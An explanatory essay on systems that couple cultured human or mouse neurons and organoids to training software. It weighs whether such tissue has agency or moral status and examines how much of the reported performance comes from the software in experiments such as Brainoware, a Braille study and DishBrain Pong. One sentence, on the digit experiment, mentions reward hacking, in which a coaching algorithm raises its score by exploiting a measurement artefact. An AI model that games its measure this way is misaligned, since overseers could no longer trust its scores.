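# Agency and moral status in hybrid systems of neural tissue and training algorithms

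## The systems, the terms and the question

Hybrid systems of neural tissue and training algorithms use electrodes to connect laboratory-grown neurons to software, with signals passing in both directions. The software gives the neurons a task, such as playing Pong, balancing a pole or distinguishing patterns. It converts the state of the task into electrical pulses, translates the cells' activity into a move or an answer, and in many experiments stimulates the cells again in a way researchers hope will improve the next attempt. Some of the tissue is human and some comes from mice.

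In *Synthetic Biological Intelligence*, Schottlender, Zhou and colleagues (2026) date the start of this work to the early 2000s, when Shahaf and Marom demonstrated feedback-driven learning in cortical networks in a dish and DeMarse and colleagues gave such networks an external task. Over the next two decades, researchers experimented with robots and simulated bodies, mostly using animal neurons, until stem cells made human neurons available in large numbers. Researchers now call the field synthetic biological intelligence, or organoid intelligence when the tissue is a three-dimensional cluster.

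Does anything in such a system act as an animal does, or do the cells only pass signals along while the software does the important processing? If the tissue behaves as it does only because an algorithm trains it, does that count against its autonomy or its moral status? Something has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, so that others can wrong it and not merely damage somebody's property.

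### Growing the tissue

Human neurons for these experiments typically begin as skin, saliva or blood cells from a consenting adult. To turn these into stem cells, a laboratory forces them to make four proteins that switch other genes on and off: OCT4, SOX2, KLF4 and c-MYC. Takahashi and Yamanaka did this with mouse cells in 2006, and human cells followed a year later. The process takes between ten days and a month, according to *The translational journey of human pluripotent stem cells* (Thamodaran, K and colleagues, 2026). OCT4 and SOX2 activate the network of genes that keeps a cell unspecialised and shut down the genes that made it, for example, a skin cell. KLF4 helps the cell survive the change. c-MYC speeds up the process, but its gene can cause cancer. In early studies, about one in five mice produced with such cells developed tumours, and many protocols now use a milder relative of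 c-MYC instead. The resulting cells, called induced pluripotent stem cells, can divide indefinitely and give rise to all the main tissue types of the body.

The laboratory then supplies signalling molecules in roughly the order an embryo would, so that the cells commit first to a broad layer of the embryo and later to a particular cell type. A quicker method directly forces the cells to express the genes that specify the type. The neurons tend to be immature either way. Thamodaran and colleagues describe them as fetal-like, at least in standard flat cultures.

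A neural culture is a set of neurons grown in a dish, usually in a flat layer. A neural organoid is a three-dimensional cluster that reproduces some features of a developing brain region. To make an organoid, researchers gently spin young cells together and keep them in a plate to which they do not easily stick, so that the cells assemble into a ball (Kagan, Gyngell and colleagues, 2023, *The technology, opportunities, and challenges of Synthetic Biological Intelligence*). They embed the ball in a supporting gel, then either leave it to develop unguided or steer it toward one region with a timed series of molecules over weeks or months. The steering can fail. Annie Kathuria of Johns Hopkins University once tried to make a type of nerve-cell cluster and got brainstem organoids instead (Undark, *As Brain Organoid Science Grows More Complex, So Do the Questions*). Her month-old organoids measure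 about a millimetre across.

Brain organoids do not grow much bigger than a few millimetres because they have no blood vessels. Oxygen reaches the inside only by diffusion, so the core often dies. Hartung, Morales Pantoja and Smirnova add in *Brain organoids and organoid intelligence* that organoids lack organised cortical layers and vary from one to the next. Hank Greely, a Stanford law professor who works with researchers in the field, told Undark that organoids are not brains, chiefly because their architecture is wrong. The word "organoid" also covers a great range of size and complexity, as Kagan and colleagues point out, so one can infer little from the label alone about what a given piece of tissue can do.

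Researchers can grow mouse tissue from mouse stem cells by comparable steps or, as in much of the older work, take it directly from an animal. The species matters to the moral question and is easy to overlook. The best-documented experiment with an adaptive coach used mouse tissue. An adaptive coach is an algorithm that selects its training signals according to how performance changed after earlier ones.

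### One signal round the loop

The tissue sits on a multielectrode array, a chip whose electrodes record and stimulate. Neurons signal with spikes, electrical events that last about a millisecond, and each electrode picks up the spikes of nearby cells. The software logs each spike as an electrode number and a time. To stimulate the tissue, the software sends a train of pulses with a chosen current, frequency and duration to a chosen electrode.

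The CL1, a commercial device from the Melbourne company Cortical Labs (where Kagan works), holds about 800,000 human cortical neurons on an array of 64 electrodes, 60 of which experimenters can use. Each usable electrode serves about 13,000 neurons on average, so the software receives very coarse data about the tissue's activity.

Schottlender, Volkova and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks*, used one such culture of human neurons to tell handwritten zeros from handwritten ones. The software shrinks each image to a four-by-four grid of patches and assigns each patch to one of 16 electrodes. The encoder, the rule that turns the state of the task into stimulation, converts the brightness of each patch into the spacing of pulses in a short burst, at rates between 8.33 and 50 per second. The neurons respond, and the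 array records their spikes for a fixed time after the burst ends. The decoder, the rule that turns activity into an answer, outputs zero or one based on where and when the earliest spikes arrive. The software then compares this output with the correct label. If they match, the neurons receive a tenth of a second of pulses at 100 per second. If not, they receive four seconds of pulses at 5 per second, at the same current. A session of a thousand images takes about three hours, and the culture rests for three hours afterwards.

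This is a closed loop because the tissue's activity changes the input it receives next. In an open loop, the stimulation would be the same whatever the tissue did. But the loop is narrow, because a wrong answer changes the feedback and doesn't affect which digit appears next, whereas moving the paddle in Pong changes the game.

An algorithm can intervene at four places in this circuit, and at each it can raise the score without any change in the tissue.

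Schottlender and colleagues compared four encoders, which are rules for turning brightness into pulses. The best closed-loop accuracy ranged from 95.6% with bursts down to 51.0%, about chance, when brightness set only how early a pulse arrived. The comparison favors bursts because the team reported the best session for each encoder, and ran 55 sessions with bursts but only one with the worst performer. Still, the same neurons can appear to perform well or badly depending on an encoding rule that a person wrote.

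The decoder matters at least as much. The team trained it in an open loop, on responses to labelled images, and then froze it. In the best configuration, it reached 91.9% accuracy before the culture had received any feedback. The encoder stimulates the culture differently for zeros and ones, so a good decoder can recover a difference that the encoder introduced.

The training signal is stimulation that researchers give in response to past performance, with the aim of changing later performance. In this experiment it followed a fixed rule. A coaching algorithm would adjust it from trial to trial, which would give the algorithm a larger part in any improvement but also create a new risk. In *Integrating neural organoids and AI*, Harris, McGivern and colleagues (2026) list reward hacking, in which an algorithm raises the score by exploiting an artefact of how people measure it, as a plausible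 but so far unobserved risk in closed loops with organoids.

Finally, somebody or something has to choose which neurons play which part. Schottlender and colleagues gave the images to moderately active electrodes and the feedback to strong but not dominant ones. With four electrodes for each kind of feedback they got 95.6%, with sixteen for each 87.6%, and with sixteen for each in a layout that included drifting electrodes 83.3%. (They write that spreading the feedback over more electrodes pushed accuracy below the open-loop baseline. Their own figures show that only for the layout with drifting electrodes.)

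### Three things that agency can mean

Kagan and colleagues define synthetic biological intelligence partly by its purpose, "goal-directed or otherwise intelligent behavior", but this definition doesn't specify whose goal it is. In the digit experiment, the people in Dresden wanted the system to tell zeros from ones. It is a separate question whether the neurons in Melbourne wanted anything, or even had a standard by which an answer could go well or badly for them. The word "agency" covers several different answers to that question.

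The least demanding kind of agency is minimal agency, in which a system regulates its exchange with its surroundings by its own standard. It does not require thought or experience. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde set out three conditions for it in *Defining Agency* (2009). The first is individuality, which means that the system marks itself off from its surroundings. A cell does this by building its own membrane, but a desk, a lamp and a pen form a "workplace" only for someone who works there. The second is interactional asymmetry, which means that the system at least sometimes modulates the exchange itself. The third is normativity, which means that the exchange can succeed or fail by a standard that arises from the system, not from an observer's opinion.

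They write the asymmetry condition as three equations:

$$\frac{dS}{dt}=F_Q(S,E) \qquad \frac{dE}{dt}=G_Q(S,E) \qquad \Delta p=H_T(S)$$

Here *S* is the state of the system, *E* is the state of its environment, and *Q* is the set of conditions under which each affects the other. The first two equations are symmetrical. The third introduces the agent, because over some period *T* a change in *S* alters *p*, some of the conditions in *Q*. Their example is a person who dives off a cliff. As she falls, she obeys the same physics as someone who slipped, but her muscles changed the conditions that put her in the air.

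The test cases show that a system can meet some of the conditions without meeting all of them. A cell that passively takes in water by osmosis is an individual, and the flow may benefit it, but the cell does not drive the flow. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease originate in that person, but they are not governed by any norm of hers. A kitten warmed by its mother benefits by its own standard, but the mother regulates the warming. A bacterium that swims toward food meets all three conditions, since it controls its own movement and its continued existence depends on how that movement turns out.

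In the full definition, a system is a network of processes, each of which depends on at least one other and enables at least one other, so that any of them would run down without the others. Such a system is an agent *for a particular coupling* with its environment if it changes that coupling in ways that help maintain some of its processes.

The phrase about a particular coupling matters for hybrid systems. Barandiaran and colleagues hold that a living thing is an agent wherever conditions require it to regulate its exchanges, though they do not think agency requires life. A neuron in a dish pumps ions and repairs its membrane, so it is plausibly a minimal agent in those exchanges, with or without a computer attached. That does not settle whether there is agency in the exchange where pulses come in and zeros and ones go out. The culture in the digit experiment receives nutrients whether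 it scores 95% or 50%, and nothing in the published results suggests that correct answers help sustain it.

The culture might still count as an agent in its task. Barandiaran and colleagues expressly allow the component processes to include large-scale patterns of neural activity, sensorimotor loops and habits, as well as metabolism. A pattern of activity that sustained itself, and that good performance helped to sustain, could supply a norm of the right kind. But one would have to find such a pattern and show that good performance helps to sustain it.

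Could the whole hybrid system, including its software, be the agent? In *I Act Therefore I Live?*, Tomczyk compares a notion of agency based on intentions with one based on the 2009 conditions. She argues that only the second can show that combined human-machine systems are autonomous agents, but the systems she discusses include humans. A footnote in *Defining Agency* raises a problem for the dish on a chip. It says that a subsystem that regulates by a fixed norm, regardless of the agent's current state and organisation, acts as an external constraint on the agent, even if it is physically inside the system. The rule that rewards a correct label looks very much like such a subsystem, so counting the software as part of the system does not make the experimenters' standard the system's own.

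According to *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026), McGregor objected in 2016 that the definition is phenomenological and hard to put into mathematics. He proposed asking instead whether it helps an outside observer to interpret the system as if it had beliefs and aims. Researchers can apply this test to a culture without knowing how the culture works inside, but it suits the present question poorly, because an observer may find it just as useful to treat a chess program that way, and because it leaves out whose standard the behaviour serves. A sceptic whom Undark (2025) interviewed about trained neurons in a dish said that they learned in the sense in which a phone's algorithm learns that he likes ski videos, or a grapevine learns to climb a trestle. He meant both comparisons to deflate the claim equally, but they differ considerably under the 2009 conditions,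 because a grapevine is alive and grows toward what keeps it alive, while the video algorithm's success benefits the company.

Goal-directed action is more demanding than minimal agency. It is behaviour that depends on what the action brings about and on how much the actor currently values that outcome. A rat that presses a lever for food meets this standard if it stops once it no longer wants the food, but not if it keeps pressing out of habit. Psychologists have experimental tests for the difference. The terms can be confusing because Barandiaran and colleagues use "goal" and "norm" interchangeably for minimal cases, so a bacterium has goals in their sense but may well have none in the psychologist's.

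Intentional action for reasons requires still more. The actor does something because she thinks some consideration counts in favour of it, and she could in principle say what that consideration was. *Transforming Agency* (2024) places human action at this level, with goals and intentions that go beyond merely biological values, but traces it to the same root as the bacterium's. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, likewise traces a single line from self-maintaining protocells to human autonomy. If both are right, the levels differ in degree of organisation, and a hybrid system might eventually move from one to the next. Even so, evidence for a lower level is not evidence for a higher one. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* similarly objects that philosophical debates about morality and free will typically assume the fourth of the levels it distinguishes,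 which it says science has never formally defined.

### Autonomy, moral status and the argument

The ambiguity of "autonomy" is more misleading. Biological autonomy is the capacity of a living system to produce and maintain the conditions of its own existence. Personal autonomy is governing one's conduct by one's own motives or reasons. A bacterium has biological autonomy but cannot have personal autonomy. A patient on a ventilator has lost a fair amount of biological autonomy but may still run her own affairs, refuse treatment and rewrite her will.

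Cultured tissue has a weak claim to biological autonomy. Its cells carry out their own metabolism, but they depend on pumps and channels to bring nutrients and remove waste. Personal autonomy requires motives or reasons, and nobody has shown that a neural culture or an organoid has any. Manipulation is usually a worry because secretly rewiring a person's motives takes something from that person. It is odd to apply this worry to a culture, because a training algorithm cannot override motives if the culture has none.

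The capacity to act is different from moral status. Few people believe we can wrong a bacterium, even if it is an agent, while a completely paralysed patient who feels pain obviously matters. Philosophers disagree about what grounds moral status. A leading candidate is sentience, the capacity for experience, especially experience that feels good or bad. People don't generally consider living human neurons enough. Harris and colleagues note that tissue surgeons remove from human and animal brains can be larger and more mature than any organoid, yet people generally treat it as having no moral status. This common practice may be wrong, but anyone who thinks an organoid matters just because it contains human neurons also has to account for the human brain tissue that surgeons remove.

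With these distinctions in hand, one can state the argument that runs from the algorithm's role to a moral conclusion:

1. The behaviour of the neural tissue in a hybrid system depends on manipulation from outside.
2. What depends on outside manipulation in this way is not autonomous.
3. What is not autonomous has no moral status, or has less of it.
4. Therefore the neural tissue in a hybrid system has no moral status, or has less of it.

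Experiments can provide evidence about premise 1, which will probably be truer of some systems than of others. The tissue might need the algorithm only to learn a skill, or it might need the algorithm at every step, or the skill might be in the decoder all along.

Premises 2 and 3 are philosophical, and no result about neurons can establish them. A defender of premise 2 has to explain why training by an algorithm excludes autonomy when training by parents, teachers and experience does not, a question philosophers address through cases about manipulated persons. A defender of premise 3 has to account for newborn babies, who do not govern themselves by reasons but whom nearly everyone thinks it possible to wrong. The two premises may also look plausible only because "autonomous" changes its meaning between them. Dependence on a machine most obviously threatens biological autonomy, but people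 connect respect for persons with personal autonomy. If premise 2 is about biological autonomy and premise 3 is about personal autonomy, the conclusion does not follow even if both premises are true.

Nor would the failure of the argument show that the tissue has moral status. It would only remove one reason for denying it.

### Four questions for the experiments

Four questions cover most of what we need to ask about each experiment. What changes with training? Who sets the standard of success? What remains when the algorithm is switched off? Is anything good or bad for the tissue itself?

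The digit experiment illustrates how hard these questions are to answer. The decoder was frozen during feedback, so further learning by the decoder cannot explain the rise in accuracy from 91.9% to 95.6%. Plasticity, a change in the neurons' connections or responses caused by activity, is a natural explanation, but not the only one. The result comes from the best of four sessions with that layout, on one culture, and Schottlender and colleagues report no comparison with random feedback. In the other combinations of encoder and decoder, accuracy fell once the loop closed, in one case from 85.9% to 62.1%. The tissue's responses may well have changed in those cases too, but in ways that lowered accuracy.

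The experimenters, who held the correct labels, set the standard of success. Schottlender and colleagues report no later session without feedback, so it is unclear whether the culture retained any of the gain.

The experimenters chose fast, regular pulses (100 per second) as the reward and slow ones (5 per second) as the punishment because of the free energy principle, a hypothesis on which neural populations tend to reduce uncertainty about their input. If it holds for cultures like this one, predictable stimulation might suit the neurons by a standard of their own, and the reward would work because of a tendency they already had. But a tendency to settle under regular input does not amount to a benefit, much less a pleasure. The paper uses "reward" and "punishment" as names for the two settings of a pulse generator.

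## Organoids whose signals are classified by trained software

In the digit experiment, the decoder already did well before the culture had received any feedback. Some groups build systems that rely entirely on this effect. They stimulate a human organoid, record its response and train only the software that reads the recording. The organoid receives no feedback on whether an answer was correct, and the simplest designs are open loops, in which its responses don't affect later stimulation.

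### A fixed medium and a trained readout

Engineers call this method reservoir computing. The reservoir is a complicated medium that responds to an input in many places at once. *Neuromorphic Devices and Computing for Sensing, Memory, and Control* describes it as a high-dimensional network with fixed weights, meaning that the strengths of its connections don't change. Engineers train only the readout, a simple decoder.

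A medium that mixes its inputs can make a hard problem easy. Suppose the task is to answer 1 if exactly one of two pulses arrives, and 0 if neither or both do. No weighted sum of the two pulses gets all four cases right. But if the medium contains a neuron that fires only when both pulses arrive, the readout can add the two pulses and subtract twice that neuron's activity, which gives the right answer in every case. Nobody has to design the neuron, because a large, densely connected network is likely to contain something close enough, and training finds the weights that use it.

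The medium's activity also briefly outlasts the input, so it carries a trace of what came just before, which helps with speech and other sequences. *Minimal approach to neuro-inspired information processing* describes the traditional version as using the transient responses of a randomly coupled artificial network, and likens this to the locust's olfactory system. The medium need not be alive, or even a network of neurons. For example, Abreu Araujo, Riou and colleagues (2020) studied speech recognition with magnetic devices in *Role of non-linear data processing on speech recognition task*.

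The simplest readout is linear:

$$y = Wx$$

Here *x* is a list of spike counts, one for each recorded neuron or electrode, *W* is a table of weights, and *y* is the resulting score or list of scores. With many possible answers, *W* has one row for each, and the software picks the answer with the highest score. To train the readout, researchers collect responses for which they know the correct answer. They put the responses side by side as the columns of a matrix *X*, put the correct answers in a matrix *T*, and choose the weights that make the total squared error as small as possible:

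$$\min_W \lVert WX-T\rVert^2 \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad W = TX^{\mathsf T}\,(XX^{\mathsf T})^{-1}$$

(The formula works when the matrix in brackets has an inverse. When it has none, software commonly adds a small constant to the diagonal.)

An imaginary piece of tissue has two inputs, A and B, and three recorded neurons. The target score is +1 for A and −1 for B, and the software outputs "A" whenever the score is positive. The table shows four trials, scored first with arbitrary weights and then with weights fitted by least squares.

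| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Score with W = (0, 0, 1) | Score with W = (½, −½, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | −1 |

The arbitrary weights use only neuron 3, whose firing is unrelated to the input. Every score is positive, so the software outputs "A" each time and is right on two of the four trials. For these trials $TX^{\mathsf T}$ is (4, −4, 0), and the formula gives weights of ½, −½ and 0. With these weights, the readout subtracts neuron 2's firing from neuron 1's, ignores neuron 3, and gets all four trials right from the same spikes.

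If the experimenter swaps the labels and retrains the classifier, its weights change sign and it gives the opposite answers for the same spikes, again with perfect accuracy. The standard of success is in *T*, which never reaches the neurons.

Researchers normally test a readout on responses that they kept out of its training, because a readout with enough weights can memorise the responses it was trained on. Good performance on new responses shows that the tissue reacts to different inputs in consistently different ways, but not that it has learned to do so.

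### Brainoware

*Brain organoid reservoir computing for artificial intelligence* (Cai et al., 2023) describes Brainoware, the best-known early case, which uses human brain organoids on high-density multielectrode arrays. Feng Guo, who presented the system at a physics meeting, describes silicon hardware on both sides of the organoid and an output layer that is trained. Live Science's *In a 1st, scientists combine AI with a 'minibrain'* therefore calls the organoid only the "middle layer" of the computation.

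The first task was to recognise speakers, though it is usually called speech recognition. According to Popular Science's *A 'brain organoid' biochip displayed serious voice recognition and math skills*, the team converted 240 clips of Japanese men into electrical signals, and the system had to identify which of eight speakers had produced a single vowel sound. The readout was a logistic regression, which forms weighted sums like those above and turns them into probabilities. *Advanced Brain‐on‐a‐Chip for Wetware Computing* gives its accuracy as 78.0%, plus or minus 5.2 points, and *Real-time sensing-integrated organoid-on-a-chip platforms* gives about 51% before training.

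The second task was to predict the Hénon map, a standard example of chaos:

$$x_{n+1}=1-a\,x_n^2+y_n \qquad y_{n+1}=b\,x_n$$

With the usual constants (*a* = 1.4, *b* = 0.3), this rule produces a sequence that never settles, and two nearly identical starting points soon lead to quite different values. It is a reasonable test for a reservoir because a linear readout can't compute the rule's squared term by itself, so the nonlinearity has to come from the reservoir. With linear regression as the readout, Brainoware reached a regression score of 0.8233, where 1 would be perfect.

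It is unclear whether the training improved the readout, changed the tissue, or both. With eight speakers, a readout with arbitrary weights would name the right one about 12.5% of the time. The starting figure of 51% is four times that, so the team had probably already fitted the readout to some labelled responses by then. Fitting it to more labelled examples could account for part of the later gain. Changes in the tissue could also have contributed. The team described unsupervised learning, in which the organoid receives the clips repeatedly with no signal about who is speaking, and the review that gives the 51% figure also reports that the organoid's functional connectivity changed. A living reservoir is never quite fixed, because organoids form synapses and express genes associated with plasticity.

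Researchers can help separate the two explanations by blocking synaptic plasticity with a drug and repeating the training. A gain that comes from the readout should remain, while a gain that comes from the tissue should shrink or vanish. Cai's team ran a test of this kind and took it as evidence that plasticity contributed. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because the drug may also alter how neurons fire, which would give the readout poorer data whether or not the tissue had been learning. Comparing treated and untreated organoids before any training would help rule that out.

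Brainoware may well combine a trained readout with tissue that changed. But even if the tissue did change, it did so through exposure to its input. It received no reward when the system identified a speaker correctly, and it had no way of learning that there were eight speakers.

### The Braille study

In *Encoding tactile stimuli for Braille recognition with organoids*, Liu, Philamore and Ward-Cherrier (2026) ran the same classifier with and without the organoid, so their results show unusually clearly how much the organoid contributes.

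Researchers in Bristol used human forebrain organoids about half a millimetre across, which the company FinalSpark keeps alive and rents out over the internet. Each organoid contains about 10,000 neurons, according to *Computers Made of Human Brain Tissue Identify Braille Letters In Breakthrough* (Ferreira, 2026). Each sits on eight electrodes. A robot arm slid a soft touch sensor across each of the 26 Braille letters ten times at each of five depths, which gave 1,300 recordings.

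The encoder divides the sensor's surface into eight regions, one for each electrode, and takes four measurements from each region. The number of touch events sets the number of pulses, from 4 to 10, and the duration of contact sets the length of each pulse. The time of peak activity sets the delay before the pulses start, up to 4 milliseconds, and the unevenness of the contact sets the current. The array then counts spikes at each electrode for half a second, excluding the first 10 milliseconds because the stimulation contaminates the recording. A support vector machine, a standard classifier that finds the boundary with the widest gap between classes, uses the eight counts from each touch to identify the letter.

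Classification accuracy was about 57% for one organoid and 59%, 62% and 67% for three others read separately, an average of 61% across the four. Guessing would give 3.85%. When Liu and colleagues combined the counts from those three others into one list of 24 numbers, accuracy rose to 83%.

Then they gave the classifier the stimulation settings themselves, with no organoid involved, and it scored 82%.

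Almost all the information needed to identify the letters was therefore in the pulses before they reached any neuron. Sending the pulses through one organoid and reading eight spike counts loses much of it. Using three organoids, which give three times as many readings, recovers about as much as the classifier could get from the pulses directly. Liu and colleagues fairly describe the organoids as preserving the information, but this falls far short of reading the letters.

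The researchers make a stronger claim based on tests with noise, concluding that the organoid stage is more than a redundant intermediate step. When they corrupted half the channels in four different ways, the three-organoid system scored between 68% and 83%, and the direct version scored between 55% and 67%. But they added the noise to the recorded spike counts, after the tissue had responded, so the organoids never received noisy input. A plausible explanation for the difference is that the organoids mix the signals. In the direct version, corrupting a channel damages the only record of one region of the sensor. An organoid spreads the effect of each region over several electrodes, so the undamaged channels still carry some information about it. That would be a real contribution, like that of a reservoir in reservoir computing, but an arbitrary mixing step in software might do the same,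 and the study doesn't include that comparison.

A similar question applies to the gain from adding organoids. Liu told Ferreira that the mechanism is still unknown. Her team hypothesizes that the organoids respond in similar but not identical ways, like three people who each notice different details of an object. Alternatively, three noisy readings may simply be more accurate than one. Presenting each letter three times to a single organoid and combining the responses would help to distinguish these explanations.

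Liu and colleagues state that the experiment studied encoding and decoding and was not a direct test of organoid learning or long-term plasticity. The organoids received no feedback, and the team trained only the classifier.

### Three organoids in Tokyo

A University of Tokyo team led by Yoshiho Ikeuchi has better evidence of change in the tissue. It had already joined human organoids through bundles of axons, the long fibres that carry signals away from neurons. According to the University of Tokyo's *What are neural organoids?*, the team usually places the organoids in neighbouring chambers of a chip, where narrow channels guide the axons across. *Complex activity and short-term plasticity of human cerebral organoids* reported that organoids connected this way produce stronger and more complex rhythms than single ones, and that their responses to stimulation show short-term plasticity.

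In the 2026 study, described by Starr (2026) in *Scientists Connected 3 Human Mini-Brains in a Dish*, the team put one, two or three human organoids on each chip and gave them more than two weeks to connect. Every day for the next two weeks, the team stimulated two sites 100 times each and recorded activity elsewhere. On chips with one organoid, both sites were in that organoid. On chips with two, both sites were in one organoid, and the team recorded from the other. On chips with three, the two sites were in different organoids, and the team recorded from the third.

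A classifier then predicted from the recorded activity which site had received the pulses. The researchers had deliberately chosen sites whose effects were hard to tell apart, so at first it was right about half the time, no better than guessing. The two signals became increasingly distinct in the networks of three organoids but remained hard to distinguish in single organoids and pairs. In the networks of three, the third organoid's responses also became faster and more stable.

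The classifier serves here as a measuring instrument. At the start it could find no usable difference in the spikes, and training a readout can't extract a difference that isn't there, so the responses had to change for the score to rise. (In the imaginary example above, no weights would have helped if all three neurons had behaved like neuron 3.) The team also kept some three-organoid networks unstimulated, which provides a check on whether two more weeks of growth alone would have raised the score. The team attributes the change to the repeated input.

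The choice of sites probably doesn't explain why the three-organoid networks improved. Pairs of sites picked because they looked alike on one day will tend to look a little less alike the next, just by chance, but this should also have helped the single organoids and the two-organoid networks, which didn't improve. It is less certain that the number of organoids matters. The two signals started in different organoids only in the three-organoid networks, so the separation of the sources may matter more. Testing a three-organoid network with both sites in the same organoid would help separate the two explanations.

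Starr puts "learned" in quotation marks when describing the organoids, which seems about right. The pulses followed the same schedule whatever the tissue did, so none of them was a training signal, and no response counted as a mistake. The third organoid came to react differently to two sources, as tissue with plasticity might after 2,800 pulses, but only the researchers had a use for the difference.

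### What follows for agency

Where only the decoder improves, as in the Braille study, the improvement is no evidence of agency in the tissue. It also gives less support than one might expect to the premise that the tissue's behaviour depends on outside manipulation. The organoids' firing depended on the pulses but not on the training, so every spike would have been the same if Liu and colleagues had deleted the classifier. The answers did depend on the algorithm, but they were not something the organoids did. With other labels, the same 1,300 responses could have been used to train a classifier that separates vowels from consonants.

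The tissue plays a larger part in the Tokyo result, because whatever changed in those networks was in the neurons and their connections and would have been there even if nobody had run a classifier. This arguably bears on one of the conditions for minimal agency that Barandiaran and colleagues set out, since the network altered how later pulses would affect it. But they also require a standard that belongs to the system, and nothing in the experiment suggests that telling the two sources apart made any difference to how the third organoid fared. Plasticity is probably necessary for an organoid to learn to act, but many changes in nervous tissue, including lasting ones, involve no action.

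An open loop is a further obstacle to goal-directed action, because the organoid's activity has no effects that the organoid could detect. The next letter arrives on schedule whatever the response, so the tissue can't learn from the consequences of its activity, however capable it might be. Closed-loop game play is therefore a better place to look for goal-directed action.

None of this shows that the tissue lacks agency or moral status in general. A volunteer could lie in a brain scanner and look at letters while researchers train software to identify each letter from her brain activity. The software could improve even though she gets no feedback and her brain activity has no effect on which letter comes next. She would be as passive in this task as the organoid is in its own, but she is obviously an agent whom the researchers could wrong. We know this from other facts about her, and reasons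 to think the same of an organoid would also have to come from something other than how accurately software classifies its signals.

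## Neurons in a dish playing Pong

In DishBrain, a system that Cortical Labs built in Melbourne, cultured neurons affect their later input, whereas the Braille organoids could not affect which letter came next. The neurons, human in some cultures and mouse in others, control the paddle in a simplified version of the arcade game Pong, and the pulses they receive next depend on whether the paddle hits the ball. *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) reported that both kinds of culture improved within a 20-minute session. It attributed this to a general tendency of living systems to avoid unpredictable input, and called the behaviour goal-directed, intelligent and sentient. The evidence that the cultures adapted is fairly good. It is much less clear that they had a goal, and the claim about sentience depends on how one defines the word.

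### Wiring a culture into the game

The mouse neurons come from the cortex of 15-day-old embryos, and the human neurons grow from induced pluripotent stem cells. The team spreads roughly a million cells in a flat layer over a multielectrode array with about 26,000 electrodes, of which the software can read 1,024 at a time. Mouse cultures are ready to play after about ten days, and human cultures grown by the team's main method are ready after about eighty.

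Eight electrodes signal the ball's position to the neurons. The choice of electrode encodes the ball's height relative to the paddle, and the pulse rate encodes its distance, rising from 4 pulses per second at the far wall to 40 as the ball reaches the paddle. Every 10 milliseconds, the software counts spikes in two motor regions elsewhere on the array. The paddle moves up if region 1 is more active and down if region 2 is. The team assigned these regions in advance, so the cells in them are not specially suited to controlling the paddle.

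Few cultures fire equally in both regions, so the software rescales the activity in each toward a common rate. DishBrain's decoder has no trained weights, so it cannot improve during play, unlike Brainoware's readout, which could get better at decoding an organoid that had not changed.

The feedback has the same pulse rates and durations as in the digit experiment. When the paddle hits the ball, all eight electrodes deliver the brief, fast pulses together, and the game continues. When it misses, the culture receives the four seconds of slow pulses at random electrodes and times, at twice the voltage. After a pause, the ball starts again in a random direction. The two kinds of feedback therefore differ in strength and duration as well as predictability.

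This rule stayed the same however well or badly a culture played, so DishBrain had no adaptive training algorithm, but an adaptive algorithm did help to design it. In a pilot study, a program called EXP3 chose a layout of motor regions for each rally, and increasingly chose layouts with which the ball came back more often. For all later cultures, Kagan and colleagues used the layout that EXP3 had chosen most often.

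The pilot also exposed a technical fault in which a stimulating pulse can register on other electrodes as if neurons had fired. The ball's position could then move the paddle even if the cells did nothing. The team concluded that its first method of screening out these false spikes was unreliable, and replaced it with one that discards the motor reading whenever the software sends a pulse. This risk made it important to run the same game on arrays with no cells.

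The cells never see a screen. Scientific American explained that the researchers converted the stimulation and the responses into a picture of the game. A blogger at The NESS (2022) called Pong essentially a metaphor, since one could draw the same signals in hundreds of other ways. That is a good reason not to imagine the neurons watching a ball, but it doesn't count against learning, because the relation between the culture's activity and its later input exists however the signals are drawn.

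### How much the cultures improved

The main comparison covered 399 sessions.

| Group | Sessions | Source of the sessions | What moved the paddle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human cultures | 138 | 11 cultures | Neurons that received the game's signals |
| Mouse cultures | 101 | 9 cultures | Neurons that received the game's signals |
| Resting cultures | 42 | 20 cultures | Neurons that received no signals |
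| Arrays without cells | 80 | 6 arrays | Electrical noise in the nutrient medium |
| Simulation | 38 | 3 random seeds | Random numbers |

The team measured average rally length (hits per miss) and compared the first 5 minutes of each session with the last 15. Only the human and mouse cultures that received the game's signals improved, and in the last 15 minutes both outperformed every control group, including electrically inactive human kidney cells. They also missed fewer serves and had more rallies of over three hits. The simulated paddle moved more than any other but did no better than the other controls, so more paddle movement alone does not explain the cultures' improvement.

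The effect is small. Habibollahi, Kagan and colleagues (2023) studied human and mouse cultures in the same system in *Critical dynamics arise during structured information presentation*. They found 0.75 hits per miss at rest and 0.90 with the full feedback, so the paddle met the ball about 43% of the time at rest and about 47% with feedback.

The reported statistics also make the result look more certain than it is. For the rise in the human cultures, Kagan and colleagues give a p-value of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹, which assumes that all 138 sessions are independent. But the sessions came from 11 cultures, and sessions with the same culture probably resemble one another. With 11 independent units, the same test statistic would give a p-value of about 10⁻⁶. That would still be strong evidence, although averaging by culture could change the statistic.

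In the first five minutes, the human cultures did worse than the mouse cultures, the simulation and even the arrays with no cells, so some of their later rise may be recovery. If the first pulses drove a human culture's paddle to one side and this disturbance wore off as the cells got used to being stimulated, the score would climb back to the level of the controls without any learning. Kagan and colleagues suggest that the cultures may have been controlling the paddle badly at first or perhaps exploring, but either could produce a low score.

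The human cultures started with a deficit, and recovery from it could explain some of their rise but not why they ended above the controls. Their final score is therefore better evidence of learning than the size of their rise. The mouse cultures had no initial deficit, so they are clearer evidence of improvement.

The slow start also complicates the comparison between species. The human cultures ended up playing slightly better than the mouse cultures, which Kagan and colleagues present as preliminary evidence that human neurons process information better. But the cultures also differed in age, in how the team obtained the cells and probably in their mix of cell types, and any of these differences might explain the small gap.

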